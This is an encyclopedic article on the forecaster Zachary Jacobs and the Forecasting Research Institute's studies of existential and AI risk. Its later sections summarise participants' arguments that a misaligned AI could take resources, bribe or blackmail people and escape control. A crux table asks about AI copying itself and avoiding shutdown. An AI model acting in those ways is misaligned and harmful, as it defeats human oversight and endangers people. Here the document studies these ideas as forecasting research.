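# Zachary Jacobs: Forecasting Research on Existential Risk and AI

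## Zachary Jacobs's career and role at the Forecasting Research Institute

Zachary Jacobs, who also publishes as Zach Jacobs, studies how well people, and lately language models, can estimate the probability of future events. Jacobs works at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research nonprofit that announced its founding in December 2022 and named Jacobs as one of six core team members. Jacobs has since co-written FRI's main studies of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), of why informed people disagree sharply about the danger from AI, and of whether language models forecast as accurately as people.

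The studies on risk draw readers partly because humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no past rate from which to calculate the probability. Anyone who wants a number has to rely on somebody's judgement, and needs a reason to trust it over someone else's. The work on language models has a more practical following among people who build forecasting systems. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one such system, lists ForecastBench, which Jacobs helped build, as one of the three major benchmarks that keep adding new questions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* still cited ForecastBench in November 2026.

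The papers and posts carrying Jacobs's name don't include a job title or any information about their education, earlier jobs or route into forecasting. All of the studies are joint work. The probabilities in them come from the participants, so they don't show what Jacobs personally believes.

### The institute and its people

FRI grew out of a famous forecasting tournament, a contest in which many people give probabilities for the same questions and the organisers score them once the answers are known. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the four-year tournament on hard geopolitical and economic questions. Philip Tetlock, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and FRI's co-founder and chief scientist, entered it in 2011 with a colleague, Barbara Mellers. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts that their online volunteers won against a field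 of more than 25,000 forecasters and did better even than the intelligence analysts. As part of their method, Tetlock and Mellers picked out the top 2% of the volunteers, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams where they could improve one another's reasoning. Tetlock concluded that outlook, including a readiness to change one's mind when the facts change, mattered more than expertise in separating good forecasters from bad ones.

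Because of that conclusion, much of Jacobs's work compares superforecasters with domain experts. A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions. A domain expert is a specialist in the subject of the question, such as AI, nuclear weapons or biology, so a virologist is a domain expert on pandemics but close to a layperson on computer chips. FRI's results for "experts" sometimes combine people from different fields. On a few questions about AI progress in the institute's 2022 tournament, about a third of the "experts" were specialists in some other field.

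The credentials of superforecasters and experts don't establish which group is right about the next hundred years. Superforecasters earned theirs mostly on geopolitical questions whose answers were known fairly soon. Experts know more about how a given disaster might unfold, but some may have entered the field because they were already worried about it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's founders thought the early research had left a gap. Tetlock and his co-authors had chosen experimental conditions that gave the cleanest evidence about forecasting itself, so the institute describes their work as "a proof of concept, rather than a roadmap". It set out to answer open scientific questions, above all how to handle very unlikely events, distant or unobservable outcomes, and subjects too complex for a single question. It also aimed to make forecasting more useful to decision-makers, for instance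 by mapping where important disagreements lie.

The plans for the first two years were fairly concrete:

- a quick, cheap test for spotting accurate forecasters
- "conditional trees" for AI risk, which lay out earlier events that would signal a rise in the danger
- ways of rewarding honest answers to questions nobody can check, such as reciprocal scoring, where a forecaster earns points for predicting what another skilled group will say
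- "epistemic audits", meant to help organisations find the disagreements that bear on their choices

Much of this remains in the institute's current programme. Its *About FRI* describes panels of experts and skilled forecasters, new methods for hard-to-forecast outcomes, and forecasts of what would happen if a government adopted a given policy, for example on nuclear risk.

The founding core team consisted of Tetlock, Jacobs, Michael Page, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and Tegan McCaslin. Karger and Rosenberg are Jacobs's most frequent co-authors. Karger is FRI's research director and a senior economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Rosenberg is chief executive and a co-founder, by Rosenberg's own account in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*. A third frequent co-author,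 Molly Hickman, is a data analyst with a master's degree in computer science. Before joining FRI, Hickman tested crowdsourced intelligence projects at MITRE, a US research organisation, and worked at a start-up that measures the reliability of electricity supplies.

### What Jacobs does there

When FRI announced itself, it had already finished its first big project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters forecast and debated threats to humanity. The data still needed analysing, and Jacobs's first documented work was on that analysis. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with FRI, thanks Jacobs and Hickman "for the underlying data analysis".

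The same post shows what such analysis involves. Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, had published a model that uses growth rates, such as the yearly rise in spending on AI training, to estimate when AI will transform the economy. The XPT had instead asked how much the largest AI experiment would cost by 2024, 2030 and 2050. Each person answered at five percentiles, from a figure they thought the true cost had a 5% chance of falling below to one it had a 95% chance of falling below. To get growth rates from these forecasts, the analysis took the median of the low answers and the median of the high answers, then calculated the annual growth each implied between 2024 and 2050. For superforecasters this gave 6.4% to 11% a year, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91.4%. Hadshar and FRI point out that the ranges are not strictly comparable, since Epoch's is an 80% confidence interval and the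 other runs between two group medians. However, the gap is far too wide for this difference to explain.

Two of the Forecasting Research Institute's public packages of code and anonymised forecasts also list Jacobs's FRI email address for questions about the studies or their analysis. *xpt-lib* accompanies the report on the XPT forecasting tournament, and *adversarial-collab* accompanies a later study in which people who disagreed about AI risk tried to find out why.

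The notes to the XPT package describe small repairs to the data and some remaining flaws. The tournament's website sometimes recorded the median and other percentiles of a single forecast as if they had arrived a few seconds apart. FRI's code recombines them, but in a handful of cases it left out valid forecasts. To protect participants' anonymity, FRI also replaced the exact times in the public version with a running order and the stage of the tournament. Anyone who reruns the code will get a few results slightly different from the published ones, which FRI attributes to differences in how statistical programs store very large numbers. These flaws are minor, and FRI released the files so that outsiders could check them.

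Hickman and Jacobs (2023) published *aggutils*, a set of tools in R, a programming language for statistics, for combining a group's probabilities for the same event into one. Every study of this kind has to do this, and the choice of method matters a great deal when opinions differ by factors of a hundred or more, as they do on extinction. Suppose nine people put the chance of some disaster at 0.1% and a tenth says 50%. The ordinary average is about 5.1%, almost entirely because of the tenth person's answer, while the median is 0.1%, the same as if that person had agreed with the others.

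One of the methods in the package, the geometric mean of odds, falls between the two. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so 50% becomes 1 and 0.1% becomes roughly 0.001. It then multiplies the ten odds together, takes the tenth root, and converts the result back into a probability. Here the result is about 0.2%, so the lone pessimist doubles the group's estimate but doesn't dominate it. One weakness of this method is that a single forecast of exactly zero makes the result zero, even if every other forecast is high.

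The package also has an "extremized" aggregate, which pushes the group's combined forecast further from the middle. The rationale is that when several people hold different pieces of evidence and all lean the same way, their combined evidence is stronger than their average forecast suggests. A third option, the high-density trimmed mean, averages only the forecasts inside the narrowest band that holds a set share of them. None of these methods is correct in general, so it helps to know which one produced a "group forecast", especially when the forecast is small.

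### Publications

The following works carry Jacobs's name:

- In June 2023 FRI released *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the full report on the XPT. Jacobs is third of ten authors.
- In August 2023 came *aggutils*, with Hickman. Hickman and Jacobs (2024), in *aggutils*, followed with version 2.0.0 the next February.
- In March 2024 FRI published *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises. Jacobs is sixth of seven authors.
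- In September 2024 Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, introduced the benchmark for language models. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, is the version from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with Jacobs fourth of seven.
- In 2025 Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, brought the first XPT results to the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Jacobs is third of five.
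- In November 2025 Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, presented a three-year panel (LEAP) that repeatedly asks experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. Jacobs is fourth of 23.
- Also in 2025, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, gave the adversarial collaboration a journal article, in *Risk Analysis*. Jacobs is third of eight, with FRI as their affiliation.

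Author order is a rough guide to who did what. The ForecastBench paper marks Karger, Chen and Houtan Bastani as equal contributors, which suggests that they led the project. Jacobs was listed sixth on the adversarial collaboration report and third on the journal article, perhaps because Jacobs did more of the later work.

FRI has also published a good deal without Jacobs as an author, including *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) and *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

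### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually compare the accuracy of groups of forecasters using the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, Karger and colleagues define it as (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

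A well-judged 70% forecast should miss three times in ten, so a single score means little, and researchers average over many questions. They also like the Brier score because it rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which rearranges to p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when f equals p, so overstating or understating the probability makes the expected score worse. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports it expects a score of 0.21. Reporting 90% to sound decisive raises that to 0.25, the same score a 50% forecast would get.

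Forecasts of very unlikely events are hard to judge by their scores. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance and another gives it 5%, their estimates differ by a factor of fifty, and a government might reasonably act on one but not the other. If the catastrophe does not occur, their scores are 0.000001 and 0.0025, a difference that would be lost in the normal variation in scores across a few dozen other questions. The outcome would not prove the second forecaster wrong either, since an event with a 5% chance fails to happen 19 times out of 20. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 are even harder to judge, because the answer is decades away and nobody would be alive to calculate the scores if extinction occurred.

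## How experts and superforecasters judged the risk of human extinction

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. After COVID-19, Karger and Tetlock had noticed people claiming to have seen a catastrophe like it coming, but they found no systematic survey of a large group's views on long-term risks. Many discussions relied on a table of personal estimates in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Earlier estimates were also hard to compare. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that definitions of "risk from AI" ranged from people finding AI annoying to AI killing everyone.

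The organisers spent about six months writing definitions. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. Neither definition covers a future in which billions of people survive but permanently lose control to AI, which many researchers would also call an existential disaster. The XPT's forecasts therefore cover fewer outcomes than the tournament's name suggests.

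### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) looked for experts in university labs, companies and think tanks, and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently judged applicants' expertise from their publications and work history, and a third person helped resolve disagreements. The superforecasters came from the pool that Tetlock's earlier research had identified. Two posts, one by Williams with FRI and one by FRI, give the final numbers as 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Another FRI post has the figures reversed, apparently by mistake.

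The experts were volunteers willing to spend four months on the project, so they don't represent experts in general. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about extinction is common in that movement. The experts also included more AI specialists than climate specialists, because the tournament had more questions about AI.

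The forecasting went through four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and asked for new forecasts.
4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise its own once more.

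Everyone forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on subjects such as AI progress. They also explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words in total. To encourage useful arguments, FRI had teammates vote on who had written the best comments and explanations, and paid the winners cash prizes.

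FRI also paid for accuracy where it could, putting money in escrow for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. The bonuses were based on a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest forecasts, as the Brier score does.

### Reciprocal scoring

A few months before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explained that ordinary forecasting contests suit existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. A bonus payable in 2100 would not motivate forecasters, so the XPT used reciprocal scoring.

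On each long-run question, participants gave their own probability, which earned them nothing, and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would each say. They earned more the closer these predictions came to the groups' actual forecasts, which they couldn't see. For example, if the superforecasters' median for some disaster is 0.4%, someone who predicted 0.5% earns more than someone who predicted 5%. FRI can score these predictions straight away rather than in 2100.

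The idea is that the best way to predict a careful group's conclusion is to study the evidence carefully yourself. This only works if the group is a good one. Karger pointed out that if you had to predict a random New Yorker's answer to a complicated question, you might just say 50%.

A separate study by Karger and co-authors provides some experimental support. They divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and gave them short-run forecasting questions. One group had no incentive, one earned money for accuracy about the real outcomes, and one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid group.

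That shows reciprocal scoring can make people try harder, but not that it works for events 80 years away. If the target group shares a mistake, a forecaster who spots it still earns more by predicting the group's mistaken answer. This is one reason to ask people separately for their own beliefs. The XPT's headline results use those answers, which were unpaid.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This may not be a good reason to believe the lower numbers, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting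 the experts' forecasts.

### The forecasts for 2100

The rows below show each group's median forecast at the end of the tournament. The experts in the AI and nuclear war rows are specialists in that subject, while the any-cause rows include experts from every field.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
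| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | almost the same |

How large the disagreement between experts and superforecasters looks depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ by 2.6 percentage points, or a factor of about eight. For nuclear war, the gap is less than half a point, but the factor is still about seven. The ratio matters when weighing the cost of a safety measure against the expected deaths it prevents, because that number scales with the estimated risk. The difference in points matters more to someone trying to keep the total risk below a fixed limit, such as 5%.

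If experts simply exaggerated every danger or used small probabilities carelessly, their estimates for natural causes should also have been higher than the superforecasters', but the two groups agreed. Forecasters can estimate the rate of asteroid impacts from a long geological record, and they have no such record for AI takeovers. Forecasters normally start from a reference class, a set of similar past events. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no class is clearly correct for AI extinction, so forecasters have to choose one by intuition. If so, you would expect experts and superforecasters to agree more about natural risks than about AI, as they did in the XPT.

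Forecasts were also strongly correlated across topics, with people who gave high numbers for AI tending to give high numbers for pandemics and nuclear war. Karger suggests that people may hold an underlying belief about how fragile the world is, which would reasonably affect their view of every threat. Equally, some people may be too gloomy about everything and others too cheerful. Karger doesn't think it's possible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

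The most worrying result for anyone using these numbers comes from a public survey FRI ran alongside the tournament. Several hundred people gave a median of 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI, and both figures were between those of the experts and the superforecasters. FRI then asked the same people again after showing them a list of known small probabilities, such as the roughly 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

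Some of this was probably anchoring, the tendency of people to stay close to numbers they have just seen. When FRI removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people picked the smallest one left. They may have meant "extremely unlikely" and had no particular number in mind. One FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, guessed that tournament participants were less susceptible, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems plausible, but FRI had not run the experiment on either group when Karger gave the interview. Even a much weaker version of the effect would be large compared with the gap between 3% and 0.38%.

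Karger also warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' forecasts, since both could be wrong in the same direction. The recommended way to use the forecasts is to run a calculation with each group's number and see whether the conclusion is the same.

### What the two sides argued about AI

The two groups disagreed much more about the effects of powerful AI than about whether it would arrive. The median expert predicted that an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, would exist by 2046, and the median superforecaster said 2060. For AI having written three *New York Times* bestsellers with minimal human help, they said 2038 and 2050. But AI experts gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

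FRI's analysts summarised the debates from participants' written explanations, so the arguments come partly filtered through the analysts' choices. The more concerned participants thought:

- AI had been improving quickly for a decade or more, often faster than predicted, with no clear sign of slowing down.
- It would be hard to align AI systems, meaning to make their goals match human ones, and developers might only get a few attempts.
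- People would hand critical systems to AI anyway because it would be so much more efficient, and regulation would fail to stop them.
- An advanced system might have ways to kill on a huge scale, such as an engineered pathogen.

The less concerned participants replied:

- The current methods might not be enough without another scientific breakthrough, and enthusiasts had a long record of predicting advanced AI too early.
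- Researchers had a decent chance of solving alignment, and governments and companies would keep risky systems away from critical infrastructure.
- Militaries around the world would fight back against an AI that tried to seize control.
- Killing all but 5,000 people would be extraordinarily difficult. Some live on small islands or in remote jungle, and an AI would have little reason to hunt them down.

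The last argument is much more relevant to extinction than to catastrophe, which may partly explain why the groups' estimates differ by a factor of about eight for extinction and about six for catastrophe.

Superforecasters still treated AI as important despite their low probabilities. In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share.

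### Why four months of debate changed so little

FRI had hoped that discussion and prize money would bring the groups closer to agreement, but few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The biggest exception was the AI question. In the first, private stage, AI experts gave a 6% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and superforecasters gave 0.5%. The experts finished at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%. The gap more than halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

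Karger puts little weight even on this change. It passes a standard test of statistical significance only if the forecasts are independent, and forecasts from people who debate in teams aren't. News about AI during those months might also have changed people's forecasts.

In the 2025 journal paper, Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for why most participants stuck to their forecasts. An ideal reasoner, which they call a Bayesian agent, would adjust a probability after each new argument or fact, in proportion to how strongly it favoured one side. Two groups of such reasoners should have moved closer together after exchanging their best evidence for four months. They find the result less puzzling if participants were "boundedly rational", meaning that they had limited time and attention and looked mainly for evidence that supported what they already believed. Forecasters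 with these habits risk embarrassment on a question that resolves next year, but they face no such check on a question about 2100.

Their main evidence is that people who were strongly worried about AI gave particularly extreme answers on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. The same people also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

This fits the theory, but the first finding has another explanation. Karger compared the early part of an exponential curve to a flat line, because for a while you can't tell which one you are on. Someone who expects AI to transform the world in 2060 and someone who doesn't could honestly make the same forecast for 2024. Their short-range answers could then be similar and their long-range answers different without any bias, because the short-range questions couldn't separate the two views. The second finding is harder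 to explain this way, because misjudging what other people think is a real error, though someone could make it just by spending a lot of time with people who share their worries. The published finding also concerns strong believers in AI risk, so it does less to explain why the sceptics didn't change their views.

Several more mundane explanations are possible.

Fatigue and the format must have hurt the discussion. Commenters on FRI's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic question, then waiting so long for feedback that they had forgotten the details. Their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another kept wanting to arrange calls, because comment threads seemed too clumsy for such complicated subjects. Karger saw some unproductive exchanges, such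 as one in which an expert cited Ord's estimates and a superforecaster replied that these were just one philosopher's opinion. But these problems don't explain why the most active people also stuck to their forecasts, and a later FRI study with much more intensive discussion also found very little convergence.

*Selection of participants.* Experts who volunteered to spend months debating extinction probably already cared about it, which would help explain the initial gap and perhaps some of its persistence. The direction of the bias is unclear, though, because selection could also have narrowed the gap. Karger notes that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Three superforecasters also told him they were declining because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters generally.

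*Weak incentives.* The prizes rewarded people for persuading others, and nobody lost money by refusing to be persuaded about 2100. One could test this explanation by checking whether people converged more on short-run questions, where money depended on accuracy, but Karger says too few participants gave both an early and a late forecast on those questions. This explanation also overlaps with the journal paper's own, since both depend on bad long-range forecasts carrying no penalty.

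None of these explanations rules out the others. The later study suggests that poor discussion is the weakest of them, but the XPT results can't really distinguish motivated reasoning from a sincere difference in outlook.

The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, commissioned two reviews of the 2023 report: *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). It later used the AI model Claude to compare the report with the journal version. In a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, it said that some changes seemed to reflect the reviewers' advice, but that the authors had not adopted several major suggestions, including a request for more statistical metrics and inference. It added that the reviewers or Claude might have been mistaken, and invited the authors to respond.

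Commenters also discussed the report's 95% confidence intervals for total extinction risk, which are fairly narrow, with the upper end only two to five times the lower. These intervals measure how precisely the median person's answer was estimated from the sample, not how unsure that person was or how far the whole group might be from the truth.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute could compare the groups' accuracy. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field did almost equally well. The best and worst participant groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the scores were), which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of educated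 members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a far bigger gain than choosing one group over the other. But the median didn't clearly beat a simple formula that continued the existing trend. Individual forecasters beat neither that formula nor one that assumed nothing would change.

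FRI attributes the formulas' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. This makes the formulas a poor guide to extinction risk, because a rule that always predicts "no change" would score perfectly every year until humans went extinct.

Experts and superforecasters both overestimated progress in climate technology. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, though the experts came closer. On average, experts had given a 24.6% probability to the results AI achieved on three standard tests (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, while superforecasters had given them 9.7%.

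The Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, was the biggest surprise. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Since it happened, the Brier scores are:

- superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95
- experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

The worst possible score is 1, so both groups did very badly. Although their scores were close, experts had given the event almost four times the probability that superforecasters had, which counts in their favour on the speed of AI progress.

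It's much weaker evidence for their 3% estimate of extinction risk. FRI found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made very similar short-run forecasts, so a surprising result on a short-run question counts against both groups. Many of the sceptics' arguments, such as the difficulty of killing people in remote places, also have nothing to do with mathematics.

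By their own reasoning, even the sceptics should raise their estimates of extinction risk if AI progresses faster. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that could cheaply replace human labour) would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still about six times the superforecasters'.

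FRI found no link between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants didn't hold distinctive views about extinction. This weakens the case for dismissing the experts' fears because of the superforecasters' track record, or for dismissing the superforecasters because AI progress surprised them.

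The next large batch of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. The best short-run forecasters did not differ from the others in their beliefs about extinction, and FRI plans to check whether the same is true of people who forecast well five to eight years ahead.

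## Why forecasters disagree about AI risk, and what would change their minds

Some readers of the XPT results blamed the lack of agreement on the debate itself. They suggested that the superforecasters might never have absorbed the main arguments for worrying about AI, or that the "AI experts" might have worked on something like robot arms and been unable to explain those arguments well. In April and May 2023, FRI ran another study with fewer people and much more conversation. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the format an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what would settle it.

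FRI chose 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and explained their forecasts well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. FRI expected them to forecast more than 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Because FRI selected people for disagreeing, the size of the gap between the two groups is weak evidence about experts and superforecasters in general.

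Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute. The rest of the debate took place on a private forum, where moderators stepped in if it became combative.

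The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started taking AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

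In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's arguments fairly accurately. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against the misunderstanding theory in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because three of the concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and some people on both sides thought the other group had misunderstood them. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's arguments omitted the first one, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

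### What each side believed

The concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Humans didn't hate them, but wanted the land and resources they depended on. The participants thought an AI much more capable than people could treat humanity similarly while pursuing almost any goal, because money, materials and freedom from interference are useful for most goals, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. Like the worried participants in the XPT, they expected alignment to be hard, partly because a goal that looks safe in training might prove unsafe in new situations. They also thought companies had strong commercial reasons to keep developing AI. In their view, an AI could be dangerous without robots, since it could bribe or blackmail people, or act through computer systems.

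The sceptics agreed that powerful AI was coming, but thought extinction was unlikely because it required too many steps. Someone would have to build an AI with dangerous goals, and it would have to escape control and kill nearly everyone, all before 2100. One sceptic pointed out that nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Violence and deception have drawbacks, so an AI might find it easier to trade with people or ignore them. New technology also takes longer to spread than its inventors expect, which would give society time to respond to early accidents. Several sceptics distrusted any long theoretical argument about the future, however plausible each step sounded. They were still concerned about the danger, and one said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

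The difficulty of killing the last few survivors, which sceptics had also stressed in the XPT, doesn't explain much of the gap. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 32% and 1%.

One concerned participant called the two styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 30% chance given the ones before it. The risk is then 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If survival instead requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance, humanity survives with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the risk is about 67%. None of the individual probabilities looks extreme, but the risk changes greatly depending on which outcome requires the long list of conditions.

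### How much a question is worth

FRI compared possible cruxes using a measure called the value of information. It depends on how much each answer to a question would change someone's forecast and how likely they think that answer is. An event that would greatly raise everyone's estimate of the risk still scores low if nobody expects it to happen.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. They think a certain question has a 30% chance of resolving "yes", which would raise their estimate to 24%, while "no" would lower it to 4%. These numbers are consistent, since 0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 10%. A simple measure of the question's value is the expected squared change:

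0.3 × (0.24 − 0.10)² + 0.7 × (0.04 − 0.10)² = 0.0084

Squared changes work badly for tiny probabilities, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% hardly registers even though it doubles the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore use a logarithmic measure. It can be calculated by first giving each probability p an uncertainty score:

H(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀(1 − p)

This score is zero when the forecaster is certain and highest when the forecast is 50%. The forecaster starts at H(0.10) = 0.141. A "yes" would raise the score to 0.239, because 24% is a less certain forecast than 10%, and a "no" would lower it to 0.073. The average, weighted by the chance of each answer, is 0.123, so the question is expected to remove 0.018 of the original 0.141, or about 13% of the uncertainty. FRI calls this the percentage of the maximum, because learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would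 remove all of it.

A question like this would have been better than any that most participants found. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) took each person's most informative question, the median was worth 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. Many questions were worth nothing. In an example from FRI's data files, a sceptic called Eve (all names are pseudonyms) gave a 15% chance to a cyberattack that killed or injured at least a hundred people by 2030. Eve's estimate of catastrophic AI risk was 3% whether or not the attack happened.

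### The cruxes due by 2030

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked for about an hour's work on each of four questions. The table gives each group's median for some of the most informative questions, plus one that turned out to be useless. FRI calculated every median separately, so a row may not match any one person's views.

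| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of "yes" | Concerned: risk after yes / no | Sceptics: chance of "yes" | Sceptics: risk after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
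| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The median XPT superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| US economic growth has averaged at least 4% a year since 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

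The first question did the most to narrow the disagreement between the groups. It asks whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find all three abilities "in the wild". If the answer were yes, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold. Some of the concerned participants thought a yes would show that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, while others would be reassured that testers had caught the problem in time.

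Answering the question still wouldn't resolve much of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a typical pair, a sceptic called Blake who puts the risk at 0.2% and a concerned participant called Yael who puts it at 22.9%. After a "yes", Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, which would widen the gap. After a "no", which both think is more likely, Yael would fall to 19.4%. If the two cases are weighted by a compromise between their probabilities, the expected gap shrinks by only about one percentage point, or 5% on FRI's logarithmic measure. Most of the expected agreement comes from concerned people lowering their estimates if nothing alarming has happened by 2030.

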